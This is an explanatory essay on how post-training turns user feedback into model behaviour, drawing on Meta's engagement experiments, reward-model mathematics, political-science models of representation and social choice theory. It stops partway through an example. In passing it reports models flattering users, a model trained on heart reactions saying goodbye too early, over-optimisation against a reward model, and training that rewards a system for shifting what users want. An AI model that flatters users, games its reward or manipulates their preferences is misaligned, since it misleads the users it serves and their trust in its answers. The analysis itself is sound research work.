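# Whether AI developers' post-training choices track and correct for what users want

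## How a developer learns what users want and trains a model on it

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. In pretraining, its developer trains it on an enormous amount of text. The model can then continue almost any document, but it has no consistent way of responding to a person who asks it something. In post-training, which is all the training after pretraining, the developer uses ratings, written rules and records of use to shape how the model answers, including how long and how warm its replies are, which requests it refuses, and whether it tells people they are mistaken. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all post-train their models and repeat the process with each update.

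Users want different things from these models, and what they want changes. Whether post-training tracks those wants depends on a series of steps that translate them into a model's weights, and these steps involve a good deal of interpretation.

### The loop from users to model and back

Most user preferences go unrecorded. Users of Meta's chatbot can hold a finger on an answer they like and choose a heart, but only about one message in a thousand gets one, according to *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025). Developers can also learn from thumbs up or down, written complaints, choices between two answers shown side by side, and whether a person keeps talking or comes back the next day.

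The developer then has to decide what a trace of user behavior means. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe the whole process of learning from users and training on what was learned, for the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. One of their signals was whether the user replied within ten minutes, which they took as a sign that the answer was satisfying. That may well be true on average, but a user correcting a mistake also replies quickly.

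A developer also interprets what users want when it chooses whose conversations to learn from. Meta's team had far too much traffic to train on, so it dropped near-duplicates, capped any single character at 3% of the sample and made sure that at least 10% came from opening turns. Paid annotators then read conversations from the sample and picked the more engaging of two possible replies. Their choices, rather than users' own reactions, became the main input to the reward signal, the score that makes some responses more likely in training and others less. Nie and colleagues found users' reactions noisy even after heavy filtering. Of the five kinds they tried, they kept two, the quick reply and the thumbs up, and used them only to select training examples.

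A developer usually changes the model through two kinds of training. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the model to imitate examples of good answers. People write some of these examples, and existing models write others. Meta had several models draft replies to real users' messages, scored the drafts, and kept the best one if it cleared a threshold. In reinforcement learning, which comes next, the model writes answers, the reward signal scores them, and the developer adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the same order for ChatGPT, followed by automated tests, safety checks, hands-on trials by staff, and a trial release to a small share of users.

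The developer then uses people's reactions to the new model in the next round. Meta went through 15 versions this way, eight of them after the public launch in July 2024. It typically gave the new model to 10% of traffic and the old one to another 10%, and compared them over a week. Seven of the eight post-launch versions raised engagement, by up to 8.8% in breadth (how regularly people used the product) and 19.4% in depth (how much they used it, among those who used it at all).

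Those gains show that Meta raised engagement, as it set out to do. They indicate what users want only to the extent that people use more of what they want. However much traffic there is, people can also only react to answers they have seen. If no version of the model has answered in a certain manner, its ratings can't show whether users would have liked that manner.

### How comparisons become a score

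Developers use annotators and scores because nobody can write a formula for "a good answer" that a computer could optimise. Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on these methods, that preference data substitute for this formula. People find it much easier to say which of two answers is better than to write the better one, so developers collect comparisons and use them to train a reward model, a second model that predicts which response people would prefer.

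The standard way to do this comes from a 1952 paper by the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. The reward model gives each answer a number, r. For a prompt x and two answers A and B, the predicted probability that a person picks A is

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,A) - r(x,B))}}$$

Suppose the reward model gives A a score of 2 and B a score of 1. From this difference of 1, the formula puts the chance that an annotator chooses A at about 73%. Training penalises the reward model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to her actual choice, so the penalty is 0.31 if she chooses A and 1.31 if she chooses B. In both cases, training raises the score of the option she chose relative to the other, but the push is nearly three times as strong if she chooses B. Over many annotators, the difference in scores settles near the value that reproduces their split, which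 is about 1 if 73 in 100 choose A.

Only the gap between scores matters, so adding 10 to every score changes nothing. The gap is the same whether 73% of people firmly prefer A and 27% firmly prefer B, or everyone is unsure but leans toward A. These are very different situations for a developer trying to serve both groups.

The utility theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s justifies reducing preferences to one number if they meet certain conditions. For example, someone who ranks A over B and B over C must also rank A over C. Lambert argues in *Lecture 8* that essentially none of the conditions hold for the preferences used to train models, because these shift during and after labelling, depend on how the question is framed, and can be circular. A reward model combines tone, accuracy, length and the annotator's own culture into a single score, and the developer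 then optimises the language model heavily for that score.

Meta optimised its twelfth version too hard. The reward model scored that version's replies above the previous version's on 70.7% of prompts from user traffic. For successful versions, this win rate had been 50% to 65%. On prompts from internal testing, it was only 43.7%. With real users, engagement depth fell by 2.9% and breadth hardly changed. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had pushed the model towards kinds of replies that the reward model scored unreliably, and they now treat a win rate above 65% as a warning.

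### Weighing one signal against another

Developers rarely rely on one score. OpenAI says its reward signals assess several things, including whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and liked by users, and that their relative weights shape the model's behaviour. The simplest way to combine the scores is to multiply each by a weight and add up the results.

In an invented example, a plain answer scores 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.2 for its chance of getting a heart from the user, while a gushing answer scores 0.7 on both. The two answers are equally safe, so safety doesn't affect the comparison, and helpfulness has a weight of 0.7.

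| Weight on hearts | Total, plain answer | Total, gushing answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| 0.1 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| 0.3 | 0.62 | 0.70 |

At the highest weight the ranking flips, though neither answer has changed and no user has changed their mind.

Han and colleagues tested those weights by training three versions of a model, with helpfulness at 0.7, safety at 0.3, and the heart signal at 0, 0.1 or 0.3. They applied each signal to its own set of prompts, so the weights determined how much of the training used each signal, not how scores were combined for each answer. In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, hearts rose by 9.7% with the heart signal at 0.1 and by 28% at 0.3. Hearts are rare, so the larger gain means an increase from 100 to about 128 per 100,000 messages. Helpfulness, as scored by a reward model trained on expert annotators' comparisons, fell by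 4% and 16% respectively.

The top setting also produced a model that said goodbye before users had finished talking. Users often leave a heart on the last message of a pleasant chat, and in the training data a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as the average message to have one. The share of replies containing the word rose from 0.72% to 2.8%. Han and colleagues preferred the middle setting, which seems right, but someone at the company had to decide how much weight to give hearts, because the heart data alone could not settle it. OpenAI made a similar decision when it added a signal based on users' thumbs ratings to its April 2025 update of GPT-4o. The updated model was markedly sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them at the expense of accuracy or their own interests.

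### Who has a stake or a say

Users are only one of the groups whose wishes affect the result. Two published behaviour specifications, developers' written statements of how their models should behave, set out part of the order of priority among these groups. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) is the specification for Anthropic's Claude models. The other is OpenAI's Model Spec, and *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) explains the reasoning behind it.

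- Users can give the model instructions and can override its defaults, meaning what it does when nobody has told it otherwise. They cannot override the developer's hard rules.
- Businesses that build products on the model also give it instructions. Anthropic wants Claude to respect their reasonable product decisions without asking for reasons.
- Paid annotators supply many of the comparisons, working from instructions that outsiders normally never see. Lambert puts a typical contract for such data at around $500,000 and notes that much of the first batches ends up in the bin.
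- People affected by the output, such as the recipient of an email that the model drafted, have interests that Claude should weigh. It does not take instructions from them.
- The developer's owners and staff choose the targets and the weights. Askell and colleagues call Claude central to Anthropic's commercial success, and OpenAI names keeping its "license to operate" among the goals of the Model Spec.
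- Governments act through law, which limits what a developer may let a model do whatever its users would like.

A group's influence on training depends little on how much the model affects that group. Annotators at Meta determined most of the reward for a product they may never use in their own time, and Han and colleagues doubt that expert annotators' priorities match those of ordinary users. People who receive emails written with a model are also affected by it, but they can't rate its output.

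### Three tests of a match

Political scientists have long asked how closely legislators follow their voters, and Beyer and Hänni (2018), in *Two Sides of the Same Coin?*, describe two related but distinct strands in that research. Matsusaka (2025), in *“Congruence” and “Responsiveness” in the Study of Representation*, gives the definitions. Let Y be what the representative does and Y* what the constituents want. Congruence measures how close Y is to Y* and is highest when they are equal. Responsiveness is the slope β in

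$$Y = \alpha + \beta Y^{*} + e$$

where α is a constant and e is an error term. It measures how much behaviour shifts when preferences shift. For a language model, congruence is how closely its behaviour matches what users want at one moment, and responsiveness is how far its behaviour changes when their preferences change.

A model can match what users want without being responsive to it. Suppose a model gives answers of about 150 words because its training examples happened to be that long, and users happen to want 150 words. A year later, users ask harder questions and want 250 words, but the model still gives them 150. Its responsiveness was zero from the start, though a survey in the first year would not have revealed this.

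Matsusaka describes the opposite case. Suppose the minimum wage is $11 and citizens want $8. They then come to want $9, and the government raises the wage to $12. Policy has moved as far as opinion, a slope of 1, but the wage is still $3 higher than citizens want. He also compared 4,192 votes by legislators on 33 American state laws with referendums on the same laws. The legislators voted with the majority in their district 66% of the time, where chance would give 50%. But when he split the votes by law and by legislative chamber, high responsiveness did not go with high congruence. Votes on statutes are too different from chatbot updates for these figures to carry over, but similarly, evidence that a developer reacts to its users is not enough to show that its models suit them.

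Correction means detecting and reducing a mismatch between a model's behaviour and users' preferences. A developer can correct a model even when users' wishes have not changed, for example by withdrawing an update that made it worse. The developer first has to know whether a complaint concerns a mistake or a policy. *Product, UX, and Model Character*, a chapter on post-training in commercial products, emphasises that a behaviour specification helps people tell an intended refusal from a side effect of training. Outsiders are limited in what they can check, however, because companies do not publish most of what lies between the written specification and the finished model. Lambert describes the link from training data to behaviour as largely unaudited.

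A model can match some of what users want without retraining. Matsusaka notes that researchers can estimate responsiveness across constituencies as well as over time. Measured across users, a model that gives short answers to those who ask for them does well even if its developer never changes the default. This only helps people who know what to ask for, since everyone else gets the default.

### Delegate or trustee

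All this assumes that Y*, what users want, is the right target. Representatives have long been seen either as delegates, who do what the people they represent ask, or as trustees, who do what they judge best for those people. Edmund Burke took the trustee view in 1774 when he told voters in Bristol that he owed them his judgement as well as his industry. Matsusaka considers representation only in the delegate sense, which suits roll-call votes. Developers' own documents combine the delegate and trustee views.

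OpenAI leans towards the delegate's position when it argues against training models to decide which instructions to obey by the company's view of what is good for society, since that would make OpenAI the judge of morality for a vast number of people. Yet it acts as a trustee in keeping hard rules that no user can override and in treating the correct interpretation of user feedback as its own responsibility. Askell and colleagues ask Claude to attend to users' immediate desires and respect their right to decide about their own lives, but also to give weight to their long-term flourishing without being paternalistic. These aims agree in most conversations, but when they conflict, the model has to balance them, as the people who trained it had to.

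A delegate who reads a heart as a request has to count the 28% rise in Meta's hearts as a success, and would say that a developer who left this signal out of training was ignoring its users. A trustee would care more about the fall in helpfulness, and might serve the same users better by leaving the signal out. So a delegate could conclude that post-training tracks what users want, while a trustee could conclude from the same data that it doesn't.

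Both views have problems. A developer acting as a delegate must decide which request counts when a person wants flattery tonight and a frank opinion by the end of the week, and has little to offer people who are affected but never asked. A developer acting as a trustee can explain away any mismatch with what users want as superior judgement. That claim can be tested against users' considered preferences, meaning what they want after time, experience or reflection. If a developer overrides people's first reactions for their own good, an outsider can ask them after some weeks of use whether they are glad of it.

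## Theoretical models of following preferences that change

A developer that has decided whose preferences to follow still has to keep up as those preferences change. Political scientists have modeled the same problem for governments, and their models are simple enough to work through by hand for a chatbot. Doing so shows how a developer can respond faithfully to everything it measures and still move its chatbot further from what users want.

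### Opinion moves, then policy

In *Dynamic Representation*, Stimson, Mackuen and Erikson (1995) used the title term to mean that public policy responds to changes in public opinion. This can happen because voters replace officials, or because officials anticipate how voters will react and change course first, which the three called rational anticipation. They measured how liberal policy was in the House, the Senate, the presidency and the Supreme Court. Policy in all four responded to changes in opinion, but the size of the response and the mix of the two routes differed.

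None of this works unless opinion carries information about policy. Wlezien (1995), in *The Public as Thermostat*, proposed that it does so in the way a thermostat does, by calling for heat until the room reaches the setting and then stopping. Pollsters hardly ever ask people how many billions they would spend on defence. They ask whether the government spends too much, too little or about the right amount. The answer is a relative preference, R, the difference between the level of policy people want, P\*, and the level they get, P:

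$$R_t = P^{*}_t - P_t$$

The t marks the year. R falls if the government provides more, and it also falls if people come to want less.

Wlezien tested the idea on American surveys and budgets from 1977 to 1991. He subtracted the share of people who said "too much" from the share who said "too little" and called the result net support. For every 1% that Congress added to defence appropriations, net support for more defence spending fell by 2.7 points, after he allowed for changes in how Americans felt about the Soviet Union. People barely reacted to the budgets of individual social programmes, except welfare. They reacted to social spending as a whole, but by only 0.18 points for each 1%.

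Soroka and Wlezien (2004), in *Degrees of democracy*, extended the test to Britain and Canada and wrote separate equations for the public and for policy:

$$R_t = a + \beta_1 P_t + \beta_2 W_t + e_t$$

$$\Delta P_t = \rho + \beta_3 R_{t-1} + \beta_4 Z_{t-1} + \mu_t$$

In the public's equation, W stands in for P\*, which nobody observes directly. Soroka and Wlezien used dislike of Russia as W for defence, and the sum of unemployment and inflation for domestic programmes. If the thermostat works, β₁ is negative, because people ask for less of something as they get more of it. In the policy equation, ΔP is the change in spending and Z covers other influences, such as which party governs. A positive β₃ means spending rises after people have asked for more. The remaining terms are constants and errors.

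The British public was the most responsive of the three and the Canadian public the least. Soroka and Wlezien had expected this, because in a federal country several governments spend money on the same things and people find it harder to see what any one of them is doing. Policy responsiveness followed a different order. American spending followed preferences in five of the six areas, all except big cities. British spending did so reliably only for defence and health, and Canadian spending only for welfare and health.

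There are reasons to doubt the American result. When public debt is added to the equation, the link between preferences and spending disappears for defence and education. Soroka and Wlezien left debt out because they couldn't separate it from party control. Their policy series are also short, with 13 to 25 yearly observations each. And they concede that a positive β₃ doesn't prove that politicians were responding to the public, since both may have been reacting to something else.

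In Britain, the public sent clear signals about what it wanted, but the government mostly didn't act on them in domestic policy. Soroka and Wlezien attribute this to parliamentary government. A cabinet proposes policy, and the legislature can do little except vote the proposal down or bring down the government, so it doesn't make the small, regular corrections that a separate congress can. The three countries they studied are too few to establish this explanation. Still, the British case is relevant to AI developers, which resemble a cabinet more than a congress because the same company interprets users' signals and trains the model.

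### What carries over to a developer

Users should adjust their preferences in response to changes in a chatbot's behaviour more reliably than citizens do in response to changes in policy, because users experience that behaviour directly, in some cases several times a day. Citizens learn about budgets largely from television and newspapers, as Soroka and Wlezien explain in the Niskanen Center's *How Does the Public Move Right When Policy Moves Left?* (2022), an interview about their thermostatic model of public opinion.

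Users may react to a general impression of a model or its developer rather than to the specific behavior they complain about. *What moves (spending) mood?* (Van Hauwaert, Wlezien and Carlin, 2025) studies American preferences for spending on education, health, welfare and the environment from 1973 to 2019. Support for spending in the four areas rose and fell together, partly because the levels people wanted moved together and partly because people reacted to total social spending and to the president's party. If users are similar, some who complain that a model has turned cold may be annoyed that it has become slower, or that the company has been in the news. A developer that took the complaint literally would then adjust the model's tone, which wasn't the cause.

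Atkinson, Coggins and colleagues (2021) argue in *The Dynamics of Public Opinion* that opinion behaves like a thermostat on issues that divide the parties, but follows long trends on issues of cultural shift, as society's values change. Similarly, users' wishes about the length of answers might settle once answers are long enough, while their willingness to confide in a machine might keep rising, or falling, whatever developers do.

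Other parts of the political model fit badly. Users can't vote a developer's management out, which leaves only rational anticipation, in this case of losing customers. Customer losses are an imprecise measure of what users want, since someone who dislikes a model's tone may stay because it writes good code. Outsiders could estimate the equations for three countries because budgets and opinion surveys are public, but for a chatbot the developer holds most of the data. A legislature can also raise the health budget without changing defence, whereas a new release may change tone, accuracy and refusals together, and users have to accept or reject all the changes at once.

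### A loop with a biased reading

Soroka and Wlezien (2009) introduce their theory in *The Thermostatic Model* by imagining perfect annual measurements of opinion, free of bias and sampling error. This is a sensible way to explain the mechanism, but developers' measurements come from sources like the heart reactions that Meta's users gave to pleasant goodbyes. A small change to the model shows how much depends on the assumption of perfect measurement.

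The following numbers are invented, purely to illustrate. Suppose that warmth runs from 0 (curt) to 10 (gushing), that all users want 6, and that the model is at 3. The developer reads users' wishes through a signal that overstates them by 2, perhaps because people who enjoy warm replies rate more often than people who find them tiresome. With each release, the developer closes half of the gap it measures. In symbols,

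$$P_{t+1} = P_t + g\,(P^{*} + b - P_t)$$

where b is the bias, here 2, and g is the gain, the share of the measured gap that the developer closes per release, here 0.5. This is the policy equation again, with g in place of β₃, the other influences removed and the bias added.

| Release | Model's warmth | Gap the developer measures | True gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| 1 | 5.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
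| 2 | 6.75 | 1.25 | −0.75 |
| 3 | 7.375 | 0.625 | −1.375 |
| Eventually | 8 | 0 | −2 |

The first release comes closest to what users want, missing by half a point. Every later release moves the model further away, even though the developer's own figures improve each time. If users' wishes later rise from 6 to 7, the model will rise from 8 to 9. In the long run, it responds fully to changes in what users want but remains permanently 2 points too warm, like the minimum wage in Matsusaka's example, which moved with opinion but stayed a fixed distance from it.

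A developer that closed the whole measured gap at once would still arrive at 8, just in one release. Collecting more ratings with the same bias wouldn't help either, because even a million of them would average out to the same wrong number. A second measurement with different errors would help. For example, a developer could ask a random sample of users the pollsters' question, "too warm, too cold or about right?" At 8, most would say "too warm", and the conflict with the ratings would expose the bias. This only works if the people who answer aren't skewed in the same direction as the people who rate.

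Exaggeration is much less harmful than bias. A signal that doubled every gap would still read zero when the model reached 6, so it would only make the developer move faster. A biased signal does damage because it indicates that users want more when they are already content.

### Moving targets and old feedback

With an unbiased signal, the loop settles on what users want, provided that users stand still. If their wish moves by d points per release, the model follows at a distance. The gap grows by d each time and shrinks by g times its size, so it stops changing when the two are equal:

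$$\text{lag} = \frac{d}{g}$$

Users whose wish rises by 0.2 points per release are always 0.4 points ahead of a developer that closes half the gap. Surveys are needed to measure how large d is in practice. A lag can also hide a bias. If wishes rose by 1 point per release, the lag would be 2 points, which would cancel the upward bias of 2 in the earlier example. Users would get the warmth they wanted while their wishes kept rising at that rate, but the model would become 2 points too warm after the wishes stopped rising.

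A higher gain shortens the lag but makes the model respond more to measurement error. If each reading has a random error with a standard deviation of 1 point, a developer that closes half the measured gap will have a model that varies around the right level with a standard deviation of about 0.58. Closing a quarter of the gap reduces that to 0.38 but doubles the lag. Choosing how quickly to respond therefore takes judgement even when everyone agrees on the target.

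Delay makes a high gain even riskier. By the time a developer has collected reactions to one version, it may have nearly finished training the next, so the reactions shape the one after that. Suppose feedback is always one release old, the signal is unbiased and the gain is again 0.5. Warmth then goes from 3 to 4.5, 6, 6.75, 6.75, 6.375, 6 and 5.81 before it settles. The second release hits the target of 6, but the developer is still responding to complaints about the previous release, which was at 4.5, and so raises warmth above the target.

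Writing x for the model's distance from the target, the rule is

$$x_{t+1} = x_t - g\,x_{t-1}$$

Solutions have the form zᵗ, where z² − z + g = 0. When g exceeds 1/4, the roots are complex and the model oscillates. The size of the roots is then √g, so the oscillations grow once g exceeds 1. With fresh feedback, the model oscillates only when g exceeds 1, and the oscillations grow only when g exceeds 2. A developer used to making large changes on current data could therefore see oscillations start or grow merely because its data arrived later.

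Some of the swings in ChatGPT's tone that users objected to look like this, but one bad update and its withdrawal would look much the same. To tell them apart, outsiders would need to know how old the data behind each release was. Wlezien's argument about American policy has a similar problem. American opinion became more conservative through the 1970s and more liberal through the 1980s, and he inferred that policy only partly followed preferences, since otherwise opinion would have settled quickly. A government that followed preferences closely but late could also have produced swings, at least for a time.

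### When users move towards the model

So far, users' wishes have changed independently of the model, but users also get used to the model they have. Suppose users again start out wanting 6 and the model starts at 3, but there is no bias. With each release, the developer closes 20% of the gap and users close another 20% as they get used to the model. After one release, the model is at 3.6 and users want 5.4. After two, the model is at 3.96 and users want 5.04. They converge at 4.5.

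A survey at that point would show perfect congruence. Users would say the model's warmth was about right, just as they would have if the developer had moved the model all the way to 6. R is zero in both cases, so a developer can't tell from R alone whether it has given users what they originally wanted or worn them down until they accepted what it offered.

In general, if the developer closes a share g of the gap and users close a share h, they meet at

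$$\frac{h\,P_0 + g\,P^{*}_0}{g + h}$$

where P₀ and P\*₀ are the starting values. With g at zero, the developer never changes anything and users drift down to 3. That model scores full marks for congruence with no responsiveness whatever. To detect the difference, a researcher would need to know what users wanted at the start, or to compare them with similar people who had not been using the model.

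Bias and adaptation together are worse than either alone. In this case the gain is again 0.5 and the signal again overstates users' wishes by 2 points, but users also close 20% of the gap between the warmth they want and the model's warmth at each release. The model overshoots, users get used to the extra warmth, and the developer follows a signal that overstates their new wish by 2 points as well. Once the early movement has died away, the model's warmth and the warmth users want both rise by about 0.29 points per release, with the model about 1.4 points warmer than users want, until the model reaches the top of the scale.

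### Which self should count

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) showed how training can reward a system for changing what users want, even when nobody intends it. Reinforcement learning is usually modeled as a Markov decision process, in which a system acts, the world changes and a fixed function scores the result. Carroll and colleagues let the scoring function depend on the person's current preferences, which the system's actions can alter. If the developer wrongly assumes that preferences are fixed, the system can earn a higher score by changing what the person wants than by serving her.

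Suppose, again with made-up numbers, that a user rates each of ten conversations. If the model gives her what she wants, she rates each one 7, for a total of 70. If it uses the first two conversations to coax her towards wanting something easier to supply, she rates those two 4 and the other eight 9, for a total of 80. Training on the total favours coaxing, but training on only two conversations at a time favours giving her what she wants, by 14 to 8. Carroll and colleagues find that a shorter horizon can partly reduce unwanted influence. However, it does not prevent influence that raises ratings immediately, and it discourages useful things that take a while, such as teaching.

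The deeper difficulty is deciding which influence is unwanted. A new writer might want feedback with a warmth of 6 and get 3. A few months later, she might want 4.5, get 4.5 and be satisfied. The numbers would be the same whether she had discovered that blunt comments improve her drafts or had stopped expecting kindness from a machine.

A developer that judges by what the user wanted at the start must count the change in her preferences as a failure, even if she learned something. Judging by what she wants at the end counts the change as a success even if she merely gave up, so training on that standard rewards making people easy to please. Judging each conversation by what she wanted at the time is not neutral either, because coaxing won by 80 to 70 under that standard. A developer could also require that she prefer the result to no influence at all, according to the preferences she holds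 at every stage. Very little influence would meet that requirement, and most education would fail it. Carroll and colleagues compared eight possible standards and found that each one either permitted undesirable influence or was too cautious to be very useful.

Her reflective self seems the natural judge, since only it could distinguish learning from resignation, but it is hard to find. A developer can ask people again after some weeks of use, but by then using the model may have changed what they want. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews decades of research that gives broader grounds for this worry. People come to value an option more after choosing it, and they favour a medical treatment more when a doctor gives the odds of survival rather than the odds of death. On this evidence, asking people what they want partly creates the answer, so even a careful interview about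 someone's considered preferences influences those preferences.

Kanwal and Tran conclude that alignment should mean governing how AI systems influence preferences over time, which they treat as a control problem. They want changes in people's values to be coherent, endorsed on reflection, well grounded in what people know and protected from manipulation. These are good aims, but someone has to set the target of a control system. A developer that decides whether a user's new values are coherent enough takes on a larger role as the user's trustee than one that picks a default tone.

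### Snapshots and whole interactions

Writers on alignment sometimes distinguish static from dynamic alignment. A statically aligned model does what users wanted when the developer trained it, while a dynamically aligned model does what they want at any given moment. If users' preference moves from 6 to 7 on some scale, the static model stays at 6 and the dynamic one moves to 7.

The usual argument for the dynamic version is that people learn and societies change, so a system that holds them to old wishes hinders them. The argument against it is that a system that follows current wishes can do well by changing those wishes. However, the loop with adapting users suggests that keeping the model fixed doesn't prevent it from changing users. Users moved all the way to 3 when the model stayed fixed, and half as far when the model and users each moved halfway toward the other.

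For today's chatbots, the distinction applies mainly to developers. Users can ask for a warmer or cooler tone in a conversation, but the default changes only when the developer releases an update. Whether the default follows users' preferences depends much more on the developer's data and decisions than on the model itself.

In *Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows*, Chen, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) argue that preferences emerge while people work with a system. They therefore want developers to judge alignment over the whole interaction, as both the person and the system change their behaviour, instead of against preferences recorded at one moment. They also argue that satisfying preferences is not a sufficient goal, and that AI should complement people instead of imitating them. The paper sets out a research agenda, drawing on an interdisciplinary workshop and research into how people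 collaborate.

Their point about trajectories holds up well in the warmth example. A snapshot at 4.5 shows a satisfied user, while the whole path shows that she and the developer each moved 1.5 points to get there, but not whether she learned or gave up. To find out, someone would have to look at what happened along the way, such as whether her drafts got better, and decide that better drafts were what mattered.

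### Giving old comparisons less weight

*Right Now, Wrong Then* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2024) models changing preferences by letting the scores in the Bradley-Terry formula change over time. It adapts direct preference optimisation, a method that trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. The adapted method, non-stationary direct preference optimisation, gives fresh comparisons full weight in the training penalty and reduces that weight as they age, until they count for little.

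Suppose a developer collects the same number of comparisons each month for 15 months. In the first 12 months, 70% of people chose the warmer answer, but in the last three only 40% did. Across all 15 months, 64% of the comparisons favour the warmer answer, and the Bradley-Terry formula gives it a lead of 0.58. If each month counts half as much as the one after it, the weighted share falls to 44% and the lead becomes −0.25. The developer would then train the model to be cooler, as its current users want.

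With that discount, 15 months of comparisons carry about as much total weight as two fresh months, so chance affects the results more. This is the gain problem again, since a steep discount follows users quickly but also follows noise. The right setting depends on how fast preferences move, which the developer may not know. Son and colleagues tested the method by simulating drift with existing reward models and datasets. It did much better than methods that ignored time when preferences drifted, and no worse when they didn't. This shows that the method can follow a shift built into the data, which is easier than recognising one among real users.

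Discounting old comparisons can't remove a bias that recent ones share. If a developer's ratings overstate the wish for warmth by 2, its estimate will be more up to date but still 2 too high. A developer that discounts can also mistake a change in who is answering for a change in what individual users want. If a product attracts many programmers who like short, cool replies, the recent comparisons will shift even though no existing user wants anything different.

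Discounting old comparisons also treats preferences that changed through learning the same as those that changed through resignation. If users' preferences drifted from 6 to 4.5 as they got used to the model, the old comparisons are the only record that they once wanted 6, and the discount gradually removes those comparisons from training. The developer has then favored users' later preferences over their earlier ones, possibly without anyone at the company having discussed it.

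## Theoretical results on combining preferences that conflict

In the thermostat models, all users wanted the same warmth, but real users disagree. An AI model has only one default for everyone who hasn't asked for something else, so to set it, a developer needs an aggregation rule, a procedure that turns many people's preferences into one ranking or one behaviour. Social choice theory is the study of such rules, and most of it concerns elections.

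A developer that pools comparisons from many people and fits a single reward model to them uses one of these rules, even if it has never thought about voting, because the fitting has to settle every disagreement somehow. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, describe the loss functions used in training as implicit aggregation rules. Researchers know exactly which rule the Bradley-Terry formula implements.

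### The voting rule inside a reward model

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers. 60% of raters rank A over B over C, and the other 40% rank B over C over A. Every pair comes up equally often, and raters always choose the answer they prefer.

| Answer | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 0.6 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 0.7 |
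| C | 40% | 0% | – | 0.2 |

Suppose 60% of users rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. A majority prefers A to each of the other answers, but a reward model fitted to the pooled comparisons gives B the higher reward, because B's average win rate is 70% and A's is 60%. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved that, in general, a reward model fitted this way ranks answers by their average win rate, which is equivalent to a voting rule called the Borda count.

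The proof is short. Training stops adjusting B's score when the average win rate that the scores predict for B equals the real one:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_B-r_A)}}+\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_B-r_C)}}\right]=0.7$$

The same goes for A and C, and a higher score always means a higher predicted average. With A's score set to 0, the solution is 0.31 for B and −1.24 for C. These scores imply that 58% of people prefer B to A, but only 40% do.

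The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward model that can give every answer its own score. Real training meets none of these conditions exactly, so the theorem describes an ideal result that actual training may only approximate.

Reinforcement learning can then magnify a small lead. In the idealised case, the probability of an answer y after training is proportional to

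$$\pi_{\text{start}}(y)\,e^{s\,r(y)}$$

where π_start is its probability beforehand and s is how hard the developer optimises. If the model used to give A and B equally often, it gives B 1.36 times as often as A when s is 1, and 21 times as often when s is 10. The majority's favourite nearly disappears.

B isn't obviously the wrong choice. Nobody ranks it last, whereas 40% rank A last. B also gives higher average satisfaction if each step down a ranking reduces everyone's satisfaction by the same amount. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains the classic objection that the Borda count favours bland options over distinctive ones that some people love and others dislike. A bland option may be acceptable for a default that millions of people share, but a developer should at least know that it is making this trade-off.

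The influence of C is harder to defend. If the developer leaves C out of the comparisons, A wins 60-40, though nobody has changed their mind about A or B. If C is included, A still gets a higher reward than B unless C makes up more than a fifth of the answers sampled for comparison. Developers often sample these answers from the model itself, so the choice between A and B can depend on how often the model writes C.

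Paraphrases cause the same trouble, since ten versions of C count as ten rivals. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that weights each answer by how much of the space of possible answers it represents, so that paraphrases share their influence. The developer then has to decide which answers count as similar.

*AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023) applies Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem to reward training. The theorem covers rules that combine people's rankings of three or more options into a single ranking. If a rule works whatever people's preferences are and respects unanimous preferences, it must either make one person a dictator or let the order of A and B depend on something other than how people rank A against B. Under the Borda count, that order can depend on where people rank other options.

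A step that looks like data cleaning can change the rule for combining preferences. Halpern and colleagues note that many developers take a majority vote among annotators before training and discard the size of the majority. In the example, A then wins two majority contests, B one and C none, so A gets the highest reward and replaces B as the default. This is the Copeland rule, which ranks options by how many majority contests they win.

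### Axioms that training can break

Social choice theorists often judge a rule by axioms, which are conditions that any reasonable rule should meet. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) tests reward modelling against two of them. Pareto optimality requires a rule to rank one answer above another if everyone prefers it. Pairwise majority consistency requires a rule to return the ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair, if there is one. In the example, that ranking is A, B, C, but the Borda count returns B, A, C, so it fails pairwise majority consistency.

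It passes the unanimity axiom, however, which makes the other half of Ge and colleagues' result surprising. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of a fixed list of features describing each answer, that each rater's ranking also comes from such a sum, and that training has access to every rater's complete ranking. Even then, fitting the Bradley-Terry formula sometimes ranks an answer below another that every rater likes less, as does any method that minimises a loss of the same general shape.

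*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) shows why with a case that needs only one rater. Suppose, using invented numbers, that she cares about accuracy five times as much as warmth. Compared with a plain answer, one answer is 1 point warmer and equally accurate, and another is 0.1 points less warm and 0.1 points more accurate. She likes the warm answer best, then the accurate one, then the plain one.

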